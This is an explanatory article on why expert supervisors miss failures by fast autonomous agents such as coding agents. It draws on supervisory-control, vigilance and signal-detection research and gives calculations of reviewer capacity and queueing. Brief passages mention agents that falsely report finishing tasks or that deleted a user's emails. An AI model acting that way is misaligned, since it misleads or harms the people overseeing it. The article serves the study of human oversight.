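# Why expert supervisors fail to catch fast-acting autonomous agents

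## What a supervisor of an autonomous agent is asked to do

An autonomous agent is a machine or AI system that acts by itself, for example by running commands on a computer, sending messages or steering a vehicle. The usual safeguard is a human supervisor, who is responsible for noticing the agent's failures and stopping or correcting them. Pilots have watched autopilots for decades, plant operators have watched automatic controllers, and programmers now watch software agents that write and run code. In each of these jobs, even experts miss failures or stop them too late.

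### Supervisory control

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, describes a person who sets the starting conditions for a computer, monitors it and adjusts it from time to time, while the computer runs the process from moment to moment. The name comes from an analogy with a manager, who gives staff general directives, leaves them to work out the detailed actions, and receives summaries back. The simplest case in the report is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reverses the closing doors. In a harder case, a nuclear power plant, electronics trigger the main safeguards in an extreme emergency, and people handle the follow-up and the less threatening faults.

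The supervisor's work is a cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Sheridan, in *Automation*, adds diagnosis between monitoring and intervening, which is useful because a person can see that something is wrong without knowing what. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that because the system is complex and acts partly on its own, the supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once, and might not be able to weigh all the relevant facts even with access to them all.

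AI agents fit the old description closely. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Each user request led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than a hundred. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Many errors, such as a wrong file name or a command that affects too much, are in how the work is done, which supervisors mostly leave to the agent.

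### Four ways of supervising

How much an agent does alone depends partly on its design. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a developer can build an agent with the same abilities and tools either to consult its user before every step or to run with almost no user involvement. They sort these designs by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. For catching failures, the important difference is when the person sees an action, which gives four arrangements.

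The most cautious form of supervision is to approve each action beforehand. The agent displays a permission prompt, a request to allow one action, and does nothing until the person answers. The agent's speed therefore does not reduce the person's time to think, though the number of prompts may. Claude Code works this way by default.

A supervisor can instead watch the agent work, without making it wait, and interrupt when something looks wrong. To do this, the supervisor follows the agent's trace, the running record of its steps and reasons. Feng and colleagues describe an observer with roughly this job, who has activity logs to read and an emergency off switch.

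Under the on-call arrangement, the agent works alone until it reaches a point it cannot settle, then stops and asks the supervisor. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In about a third of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic concedes that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. The arrangement's weakness is that an agent that is wrong and shows no sign of doubt never asks the supervisor.

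Finally, the supervisor can review the finished work. The supervisor then has time to read it carefully, but any harm the agent did along the way has already happened, and the result may not show it. For example, a report can be accurate even though the agent deleted a file or exposed private data while producing it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors.

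In practice, people combine these arrangements and change the mix as they get used to a tool. In Anthropic's usage records, newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is the work the agent does between messages from the user.) Anthropic interprets the change as a shift from approving actions to actively monitoring them. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the figures don't measure how many failures users caught.

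### One failure, step by step

Suppose an engineer supervises an agent told to clear old test data from a company's storage. The agent writes a deletion command that points one folder too high, so it would also delete the live customer records. To prevent the loss, the engineer must complete six steps.

1. **Look.** The command has to pass in front of the engineer's eyes. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, uses a model in which four things govern where people look: how much a display stands out, how much effort it takes to turn to it, how likely the viewer thinks it is that something will happen there, and how much the task it serves matters. An agent that has worked well for weeks pushes the expectation of trouble down.
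2. **Notice.** The engineer must register that this path differs from the right one. Eyes can rest on a line of text without that happening.
3. **Understand.** Perhaps a colleague moved the test data yesterday and the odd path is correct. Telling the two cases apart takes knowledge of the current state of the system as well as knowledge of storage in general.
4. **Decide.** Stopping a correct action wastes time and may leave a job half done. The engineer has to judge whether the doubt is strong enough.
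5. **Command.** The engineer must find the right control and use it correctly.
6. **Have the command take effect.** The stop must reach the process that is doing the deleting, and reach it in time. Halting the agent may leave a deletion it has already launched still running.

A lapse at any step is enough to lose the records, and when the agent does not wait, the supervisor has only a few seconds for all six. The number of seconds a person needs can be calculated.

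The four ways of supervising can fail at different steps. A permission prompt shows the engineer the command before the deletion begins, so a refusal always takes effect, but the engineer can still approve the command without noticing the path. Someone who watches a running agent has to complete every step under time pressure. An on-call engineer gets involved only if the agent raises a question. In a review of finished work, the last step becomes repair, which depends on whether there is a backup.

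Wickens groups operators' failures in these breakdowns into three kinds: they don't notice the problem, they don't understand it, or they have lost the manual skill that the automation replaced. Operators tend to respond worst the first time an automated system fails, because nothing in their experience with that system has suggested that it would.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard way of separating noticing from deciding, which are easy to confuse. WISE's online tutorial *Signal Detection* illustrates it with a person across the street who looks like a friend. Greeting a friend is a hit, and walking past one is a miss. Greeting a stranger is a false alarm, and walking past one is a correct rejection.

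How often each outcome occurs depends on two separate things, your sensitivity and your response criterion. Sensitivity (d′) is how well you can tell your friend from other people at that distance, and better light or a longer acquaintance would raise it. The response criterion (c) is how sure you need to be before you wave. If you once waved at a stranger and felt foolish, you will probably need to be surer next time. You will then wave at fewer strangers and fewer friends, even though your sensitivity has not changed.

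A supervisor has to detect an agent's failures and intervene. A hit is a failure the supervisor catches, a miss is a failure the supervisor lets through, and a false alarm is a correct action the supervisor stops. A supervisor who becomes more suspicious will catch more failures but also stop more correct actions, without getting better at telling them apart. Overall accuracy doesn't show how well a supervisor can tell them apart. If one action in a hundred is wrong, a supervisor who approves everything is right 99% of the time and catches no failures. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, simple accuracy measures often confound sensitivity with bias in responding.

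The same caution applies to counts of interventions. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, possibly because they are better at spotting problems, because they have a lower threshold for stepping in, or because they no longer approve actions beforehand, which leaves more to interrupt. Many of the interruptions had little to do with catching dangerous errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

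### Three kinds of expertise

"Expert" can mean at least three things. A supervisor may be skilled in the field, such as database engineering, or have long experience with the particular tool. They may also know how such tools fail, for instance that an AI agent sometimes invents a reference or reports success on a task it did not finish. A supervisor can have one kind of expertise without the others. For example, a veteran engineer may be new to the agent, and a user with a thousand sessions may never have seen it fail badly.

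Skill in a field is narrower than a job title suggests. Anthropic's study of expertise treats it as specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never programmed can be the expert on a script that reconciles accounts, because the accountant knows which rules the script must enforce.

The table sets out what each kind of expertise could plausibly improve. These are expectations to hold against the evidence.

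| Step | Skill in the field | Experience with the tool | Knowledge of how such tools fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look | Little, beyond knowing which actions matter | Knows where the trace shows important actions, but may look less after many successes | Directs attention to the risky kinds of action |
| Notice | Sees a wrong value or path as wrong | Knows what normal output looks like | Recognises typical errors |
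| Understand | Probably the largest gain | Can reconstruct what the agent was doing | Suggests likely causes |
| Decide | Judges the stakes better | Knows how often odd-looking steps turn out to be fine | Makes a fluent explanation less reassuring |
| Command | Little, unless the person must take over the work | Knows the controls | Knows that a stop may leave a process running |
| Take effect | None | None, except through an earlier start | None, unless used to set limits in advance |

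Anthropic's data support part of the case for skill in the field. Sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time when the user appeared to be a novice, and 28 to 33% of the time when the user was rated intermediate or higher. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. A session counted as a verified success if a model judged the goal met and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. But these figures measure finished tasks, and a session can count as a success even if it contains an error that set off no visible warning. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the rating of expertise depended partly on whether the user tended to correct the agent.

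Not every kind of experience has the same effect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct once it had passed its tests. Such shortcuts save time and are often right, but they also mean that the supervisor doesn't examine the one action that departs from the plan.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic statement of the difficulty, deals with chemical plants, power stations and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. Designers regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. They leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate, together with the duty of watching the rest. Automating the routine work therefore leaves operators with the tasks it prepares them for least.

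The first problem is that operators lose skills they don't use. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may have become a beginner again. Yet operators usually take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, which calls for more skill than average.

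A supervisor also needs to know the present situation, and general competence does not provide that knowledge. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no such preparation and must act on minimal information. In the deletion example, the engineer understands storage well but does not know whether a colleague moved the folder.

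Bainbridge also argues, from laboratory studies of long watches, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more fundamental problem is that the computer is there because it decides faster, and on more factors, than a person can. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" and asks on what basis the monitor is to accept or reject decisions that human judgement was too weak to make.

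Training is part of Bainbridge's answer, and the most reliable systems may need the most of it because their operators get the least practice in ordinary work. But for failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, Bainbridge says the response must be automatic instead of left to the operator. If an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

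The paper bases its argument on other people's studies and on observation of industrial plants, and some parts apply to AI agents better than others. An aircraft in flight cannot simply switch off, but much software can stop with little harm. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its public API appeared irreversible, although a model made that judgement from limited context. Loss of skill may also matter less for now, because many of today's supervisors learned to do the work by hand. Bainbridge described a similar generation in the plants of 1983, former manual operators whose skills their successors could not be expected to have.

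The points about speed, attention and knowledge of the current state apply even to a supervisor in full practice, and more training would not obviously remove them. The remaining question is which of the six steps still fail when the supervisor is skilled, which is narrower than whether people make good monitors.

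## Calculations: how much action one person can review or stop in time

Even the best supervisor needs time to notice a failure and act on it, and an agent that doesn't wait for the supervisor keeps working in the meantime. The agent's speed and the supervisor's response time limit what supervision can prevent. Expertise can raise that limit, sometimes by a lot, but a fast enough agent will still do more than the supervisor can prevent.

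### Stopping an agent that is already running

The number of actions an agent completes before someone stops it is

actions completed = action rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to give the command + time for the command to take effect)

Noticing here includes looking in the right place, and deciding includes working out what an odd action means. Suppose the storage agent deletes the customer records at five files a second, and the engineer needs a total of 20 seconds to notice, decide and stop it. The agent will have deleted 100 files by then.

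Suppose also that the engineer spends 8 of those seconds noticing, 6 deciding and 4 finding and using the right control, and that the deletion process takes another 2 to halt. A more expert engineer who notices and decides twice as fast stops the agent after 13 seconds and loses 65 files. One who did both instantly would still lose 30.

Expertise can shorten the first three times in the formula, but it can't shorten the halt or slow the agent. If the company can tolerate losing ten files, an agent that deletes five a second leaves two seconds for the whole sequence, and the halt alone takes that long. If the agent deleted one file every two seconds, the slower engineer would have 20 seconds and could stay within the same limit without becoming more skilled.

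The formula stops applying once the agent has finished. If the folder holds only 60 files, the agent empties it in 12 seconds, and the expert saves nothing by stopping it at 13. A single command that removes the whole folder is worse, because it counts as one action and may delete everything almost as soon as it runs. Late stops do happen. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) mentions an alignment director at Meta who watched an AI agent delete all her emails.

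### How long drivers take to resume control

Studies of automated cars have timed part of this sequence. Typically, the car drives itself until it reaches a situation it can't handle, then signals the driver to take over, and the researchers time the response. In Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton's simulations of this kind, which involved no emergency, drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At five deletions a second, an agent would delete about 10 files in the shortest of those times and about 128 in the longest.

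*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* notes in its abstract that earlier research had concentrated on urgent handovers and that designers had come to rely on mean or median times. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the mean time varied between studies from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. In another analysis, of 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, the means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. But takeover times are typically skewed, so some drivers take far longer than the average, and a design that allows only the average time does not give them enough time to take over.

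These figures exclude the time a driver would need to notice a failure unaided and some of the time needed to regain control. Timing starts when the car asks for help and ends, in the definition Liang and colleagues use, at the first deliberate steering or braking, which may come well before the driver has the situation under control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study in which some drivers braked but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. Liang and colleagues found that drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to respond and that researchers recommend allowing a further 6 seconds as a margin. In that total of nearly 9 seconds, an agent would delete 43 files.

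Drivers have an easier task than the supervisor of a software agent in one respect, because steering and braking are heavily practised movements, while the supervisor has to read text and judge it. But stopping software may take one key press, with no steering afterwards. The driving studies are better evidence of how much response times vary between people than of how many seconds a supervisor would need. Liang and colleagues also found that outcomes get worse when the warning time is unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

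### Reviewing actions as they arrive

When a person checks each action individually, the basic quantity is utilisation, the share of the available reviewing time that the work would fill:

utilisation = arrival rate × average review time ÷ number of reviewers

When actions arrive faster than one person can review them, the backlog grows for as long as the work keeps coming. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 33.2 seconds for an informed decision on one of the approval screens it tested. At that pace, one person working without a break can review about 108 actions an hour. Suppose an agent takes ten actions a minute, or 600 an hour. Reviewing them all would take about 5.5 people, or nearly 3 if experts could decide twice as fast with the same care.

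A reviewer working alone would have to make a decision every six seconds to keep up. The estimate of 108 reviews an hour is probably too high, because capacity depends on the mean review time, and a few long reviews usually raise the mean above the median.

Reading speed sets a similar limit. According to studies cited in *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens a second, and adults ordinarily read about 5. A token is a word or a piece of one. The agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as a person reads, so even someone who read twice as fast would have to skip some of the output. An expert may choose better what to skip, but must choose before reading it.

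Reviewers run into trouble well before utilisation reaches 1, because requests don't arrive evenly. Several may come at once, and the reviewer can't use an earlier quiet spell to catch up on them. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply the standard formula for a single queue to people checking AI output. For requests that arrive at random,

average wait = utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation) × (1 + v²) ÷ 2 × average review time

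where v is the standard deviation of the review times divided by their mean. If every review takes equally long, v is 0. The table takes v as 1, which means that review times vary widely, and an average review of 33.2 seconds.

| Requests per hour | Utilisation of one reviewer | Average wait before the review begins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 54 | 50% | 33 seconds |
| 87 | 80% | 2.2 minutes |
| 98 | 90% | 5 minutes |
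| 103 | 95% | 10.5 minutes |
| 107 | 99% | 55 minutes |

Between the third row and the last, nine more requests an hour raise the wait from five minutes to nearly an hour. Expertise helps a lot at these request rates. A reviewer who halves the review time at 98 requests an hour cuts utilisation to 45% and the wait to 14 seconds. If the number of requests then doubles, utilisation returns to 90% and the wait rises to two and a half minutes.

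Because of the same effect, the 5.5 reviewers in the example are a bare minimum. With six people sharing one queue, the average wait would be a little under a minute, and a seventh person would cut it to about 11 seconds. People may also work worse when they are nearly always busy. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping reviewers within that limit would take eight people for the one agent.

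How much a wait matters depends on what the agent does during it. If the agent has already acted, the wait must be shorter than the time left to undo the action. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents, requires designers to make this comparison. In its main example, an agent must hold any purchase order of €50,000 or more until a manager approves or rejects it, and the system refuses the order if the manager doesn't decide within 600 seconds. If the system approved such orders instead, they would go through without human review whenever managers were too busy to decide in time.

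Even when the average wait is below the limit, some requests can exceed it. At 98 requests an hour, requests to the reviewer in the table wait five minutes on average, but about 15% wait longer than ten. *SARC* also points out that whoever writes the rule for sending actions to a person sets that person's workload, so an organisation can't sensibly choose the rule without counting its reviewers.

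### What happens to care under load

All these calculations assume a fixed review time, but a reviewer with a growing queue can shorten it by looking less carefully. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model of this trade-off, the chance of missing an error falls as the reviewer spends longer, quickly at first and then more slowly, towards a minimum that more review cannot lower. A more skilled reviewer reaches that minimum sooner.

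Suppose 10% of an agent's outputs contain an error, including 1% of all outputs where review can't reveal it. If a 33-second review finds half of the detectable errors, 5.5% of outputs still contain an error. A reviewer with twice the skill, as the model defines it, leaves errors in 3.25% of outputs in the same time, and even an ideal reviewer leaves them in 1%. That 1% is an assumption, though a reasonable one where the agent's trace omits the relevant fact.

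Bartolucci and Vivo then argue that a rational reviewer should check fewer outputs as the queue lengthens and spend less time on each check, because time spent on one output delays all the others. They derive this mathematically, and real reviewers might behave differently. If the prediction is right, a short queue is poor evidence of good supervision, since a reviewer who approves everything at a glance has no queue.

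Missed errors also create more work later. If the errors missed in the example, 5.5% of actions, each take 20 minutes to repair, the average action takes 99 seconds of human time instead of 33, and one person's capacity falls from 108 actions an hour to 36. Faster review can therefore eventually make the queue longer.

### Supervising several agents at once

Someone with several agents doesn't need to attend to each of them all the time. Robotics researchers call the number one person can manage the fan-out, and Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it as

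fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of ten, meaning one person can run ten of them. A car driven by hand has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about one.

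In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested a simplified version of the formula by having groups of eight people race for prizes. Each person had 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze, and the researchers measured the average number of robots moving. The average was 1.46 with robots that stopped at the first obstacle and 5.11 with robots that could plan a path around nearby obstacles. With the path-planning robots, it rose to 9.09 in a maze with fewer obstacles.

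Another test varied the robots' speed, which is closer to the problem of a fast agent. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut the fan-out, the number of robots one person could keep moving at once, from 2.54 to 0.89. Faster robots reached the next obstacle sooner and so needed new instructions sooner, until people couldn't keep even one moving all the time.

Expertise would raise fan-out by shortening some parts of interaction time. Olsen and Wood divide interaction into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and entering the command. A skilled person may solve the problem much faster and so handle more robots, but choosing and recalling take longer as the number of robots grows.

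A robot in the maze stopped at an obstacle and waited, so a late response only caused a delay. A software agent that has misunderstood its task may carry on, apparently making good progress. Olsen and Wood encountered a mild form of this problem when they first measured neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck. The measured time was too long, partly because people playing the game could see a robot heading into a dead end and redirected it before it got stuck. An agent may therefore need attention even while it is still running.

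Cummings and Mitchell changed the formula to allow for human delay. A vehicle may need help while the operator is busy with another one, or while the operator hasn't realised that anything is wrong. They add both waits to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In an experiment to measure the waits, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy targets on a schedule. Nine had piloting experience, though none had operated drones in service, and all trained for at least 90 minutes. Each interaction with a drone took 81.5 seconds on average. A drone waited an average of 35 seconds while the operator dealt with another drone, and 263.7 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed its problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time when the mission needed few changes of plan, and 72% when it needed many.

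Including the waits lowered the estimated number of drones one person could control by 36 to 67%, depending on the computer's role. The estimate fell least with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. In another version, the computer recommended changes to the schedule, and operators became so absorbed in perfecting it that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the comparisons between versions are weak, and the large share of unnoticed problems is the more useful result.

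Including the waits also reduces the benefit of expertise. If the averages are taken as the delay for each problem, and a drone can safely go ten minutes without attention, the original formula gives a fan-out of 8.4, or 15.7 for an expert who solves problems in half the time. With the waits included, the fan-out is 2.6, and the expert's faster problem-solving raises it only to 2.8. Halving the time that problems go unnoticed would raise it to 3.4.

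Programmers who run several coding agents seem to settle at similarly low numbers. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers, 8 of whom usually ran three sessions at once. Each developer's maximum was between three and eight, except for one who could hand small, isolated jobs to 20 cloud sessions. Even so, developers missed agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer, and lost track of which session was doing what. When 16 developers tried a dashboard built to help with this, they supervised an average of one more agent at peak and finished more work. They did not report significantly more control over the agents or significantly more success in redirecting them.

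Reid and colleagues use the term oversight saturation for the general condition in which agents act faster and in greater volume than their overseers can follow. The volume grows with the number of agents, so ten agents taking 600 actions an hour each would need 55 reviewers working at the pace used above. Each review may also take longer when agents pass work among themselves, because no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning behind an action.

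Reid and colleagues warn that saturation can persist unnoticed for a long time before a particular failure gets through. They recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the system, pausing less important agents or adding people. They also suggest planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. This usefully supplements measuring the queue because it can expose reviewers who keep up by no longer checking the requests.

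### Grouping, sampling, undoing and pausing

In the calculations so far, a person judges every action separately. Few organisations would work that way, and the alternatives can greatly change how much one person can review or stop in time.

An agent that waits for approval before each action can't build up a backlog for its reviewer. If the agent needs 6 seconds to prepare an action and the reviewer needs 33 seconds to judge it, they complete about 92 actions an hour. The agent could complete 600 an hour without the waits, so it runs at 15% of its speed, which gives the reviewer a strong reason to approve faster or switch the prompts off.

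A reviewer can also judge actions in groups. If the 600 actions form 30 groups of 20, and each group takes a minute and a half, one person can review them all in 45 minutes of each hour. That leaves four and a half seconds per action, so grouping works only if the actions in each group are similar enough for one judgement to cover them. A reviewer judging a whole group at once could miss the deletion with the wrong path.

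With sampling, the person reviews a random share of the actions. Checking one in ten would fill 55% of one reviewer's time and miss nine out of ten failures that happen only once, however expert the reviewer. If the agent makes the same mistake 20 times, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one instance. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to learn that an agent is unreliable, but it is unlikely to prevent a single disaster.

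Being able to undo actions raises the limit most. If the storage system held each deletion for 30 seconds before carrying it out, the engineer who needs 20 seconds would lose no files at any deletion speed. If only irreversible actions needed approval, a person might have few to review. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions are irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 600 actions an hour would produce about five, which one person could review in under three minutes. But something would first have to identify those five correctly, and the reviewer would have to be ready for them after long stretches with nothing to decide.

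## Laboratory experiments on long watches and rare signals

Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied work that consists mostly of waiting. They have found that people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on (the vigilance decrement) and miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect).

### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for German submarines. They had extensive training and obvious motivation, yet they missed more submarines the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Research Council volume on tank crews and similar teams. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

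In Mackworth's test, a six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face, one step a second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* reports 12 skips in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 in half an hour, so between one movement in 100 and one in 150 was a signal.

Detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more gradually for the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored it completely. Some participants received a telephone message an hour into the watch urging them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. Telling others in advance that signals would be more frequent while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025),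 a review of 75 years of this research, reports that feedback on participants' performance also reduced or removed the decline.

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that the decline in detection was essentially complete after about 35 minutes. The decline was small for static signals, such as a spot of light, and larger for moving ones, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. Teichner also complained that most experimenters gave participants too little practice, so the results may apply less to experienced observers than to beginners.

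Practice improves detection. At a symposium in 1961, one researcher reported that people who returned for a second day made more correct detections and fewer false ones. The psychologist Donald Broadbent explained that they had become better at telling signals from non-signals, since a change in how readily they reported a signal would have moved both numbers in the same direction. Fisk and Schneider (1981) trained people over several hundred trials until they could do some detection tasks automatically. During the watch, performance declined only on tasks that still needed deliberate attention. A supervisor might learn to detect one familiar kind of error automatically, but an agent's errors vary, and the wrong path in the deletion example looks normal until the engineer thinks about it.

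### Event rate and memory load

Observers may detect fewer signals because their sensitivity drops, their criterion for reporting a signal becomes stricter, or both, and early experiments gave conflicting results. In 1963 Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers grew stricter without losing sensitivity, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity in a task that required far more frequent responses.

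Raja Parasuraman (1979) proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a standard held in memory. He tested this by having people listen to sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed to judge it. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering the usual loudness. Over 45 minutes, hits and false alarms fell in every group, so listeners had become more reluctant to report a signal. Sensitivity fell only in the group that relied on memory at the faster rate.

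An engineer who checks a deletion path against the correct folder from memory is doing the same kind of task. Ten actions a minute is slower than even the slow condition in this experiment, though the lines of an agent's trace may go by much faster. Irregular timing makes monitoring harder because people can't rest between events when they don't know when the next one will come.

A later meta-analysis by J. E. See and colleagues (1995) suggested that lost sensitivity was more common than Parasuraman had thought. It combined 42 studies, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of their 138 experimental conditions. The average fall was 0.71 on a standardised scale where 0 means no change. Fast tasks that relied on memory and used simple sensory signals showed an average fall of 0.72. Slow sensory tasks that did not rely on memory showed an average fall of 0.91, which contradicts Parasuraman's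 rule, although this figure came from only seven conditions.

Some of this loss of sensitivity may be an artefact. Observers in long watches make so few false alarms that the rate can barely fall. If someone makes no false alarms in either half of a session, a stricter criterion in the second half can reduce only their hits, so the calculated d′ drops even though their ability to detect signals hasn't changed.

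Thomson and colleagues tested this idea with a stream of words in which people had to spot four-legged creatures. For one group, they mixed in creatures without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets and so produced more false alarms. When they compared the targets with only these near misses, the loss of sensitivity disappeared and the stricter criterion remained. They concluded that lost sensitivity explains little of the decrement. Critics replied that the researchers had ignored large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree that the evidence doesn't justify ruling out a loss of sensitivity in every task.

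### Depleted resources or wandering attention

Researchers still disagree about why performance declines. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that keeping watch is hard mental work. On this view, it drains a limited supply of processing capacity faster than the observer can restore it. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley describe the main rival theory in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. In this theory, capacity stays the same but more of it goes to unrelated thoughts, either because people choose to let their minds wander or because they fail to stop it. Older versions attribute the decline to the dullness of the task.

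Another possible explanation is that observers start by expecting more signals than come, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. This involves no failure of attention, and an analysis of 30 published studies by A. Craig supported it as a major cause of the stricter criterion.

Performance should decline more steeply on harder tasks if watching uses up a limited supply of attention, and less steeply if boredom causes the decline. Parasuraman's results favour the first explanation, as does an experiment by Harry Jerison in which people monitoring three displays got worse from the very first signal. But J. A. Adams and colleagues found little or no decline when people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, although the participants missed many signals throughout.

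Mackworth's telephone message is harder to explain by depletion. It gave participants no rest, but they detected more signals afterward, which suggests that they still had capacity they weren't using.

The most informative recent experiments vary the strength of the signal. Researchers plot the share of "yes" answers against signal strength, which gives an S-shaped curve, and compare the curves from the start and end of the watch. A stricter criterion moves the curve to the right, because people need a stronger signal before they say yes. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses, when people stop paying attention to the task altogether, lower the top of the curve, because people then miss even obvious signals.

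McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found all three changes. An online replication, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley, 2021), found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a stricter criterion, but only weak evidence of lower sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance*, a reanalysis of data from 553 people on a different task, found more lapses and a stricter criterion but no clear loss of sensitivity. The reanalysis suggests that McCarley and Yamani's participants lost sensitivity because they had to remember a standard, which fits Parasuraman's result.

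These findings count against a gradual loss of perceptual sensitivity as the main cause of the decrement. They don't settle the argument about depletion, since exhaustion could also cause lapses. The distinction between lapses and lower sensitivity matters for supervisors because expertise makes subtle errors easier to see only while they are paying attention. During a lapse, even an expert can miss a glaring error.

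Most of these experiments used flashes, sounds or small shapes, whereas supervisors of software agents mostly read. Gyles and colleagues tried a task closer to reading. Every second and a half, participants saw four three-digit numbers and judged whether they came from a "signal" distribution with a different average. Lapses increased over the session, and participants became less likely to guess that a signal was present. But their judgements became slightly more precise when they were paying attention, and the overall effect on their answers was modest. Signals appeared in one trial in five, far more often than a supervisor of a reliable agent would see one.

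### Rare targets

Rarity causes misses even when the target stays in view. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search artificial images of baggage for weapons or similar targets, and varied how many images contained one. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In searches like these, the image stays on the screen until the person decides, whereas the skip of Mackworth's pointer was brief.

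Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's criterion for reporting a target was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare than when about half the trials contained one. The difference in sensitivity was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The true shift in criterion may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. They still expect future studies to find a stricter criterion across a wide range of tasks.

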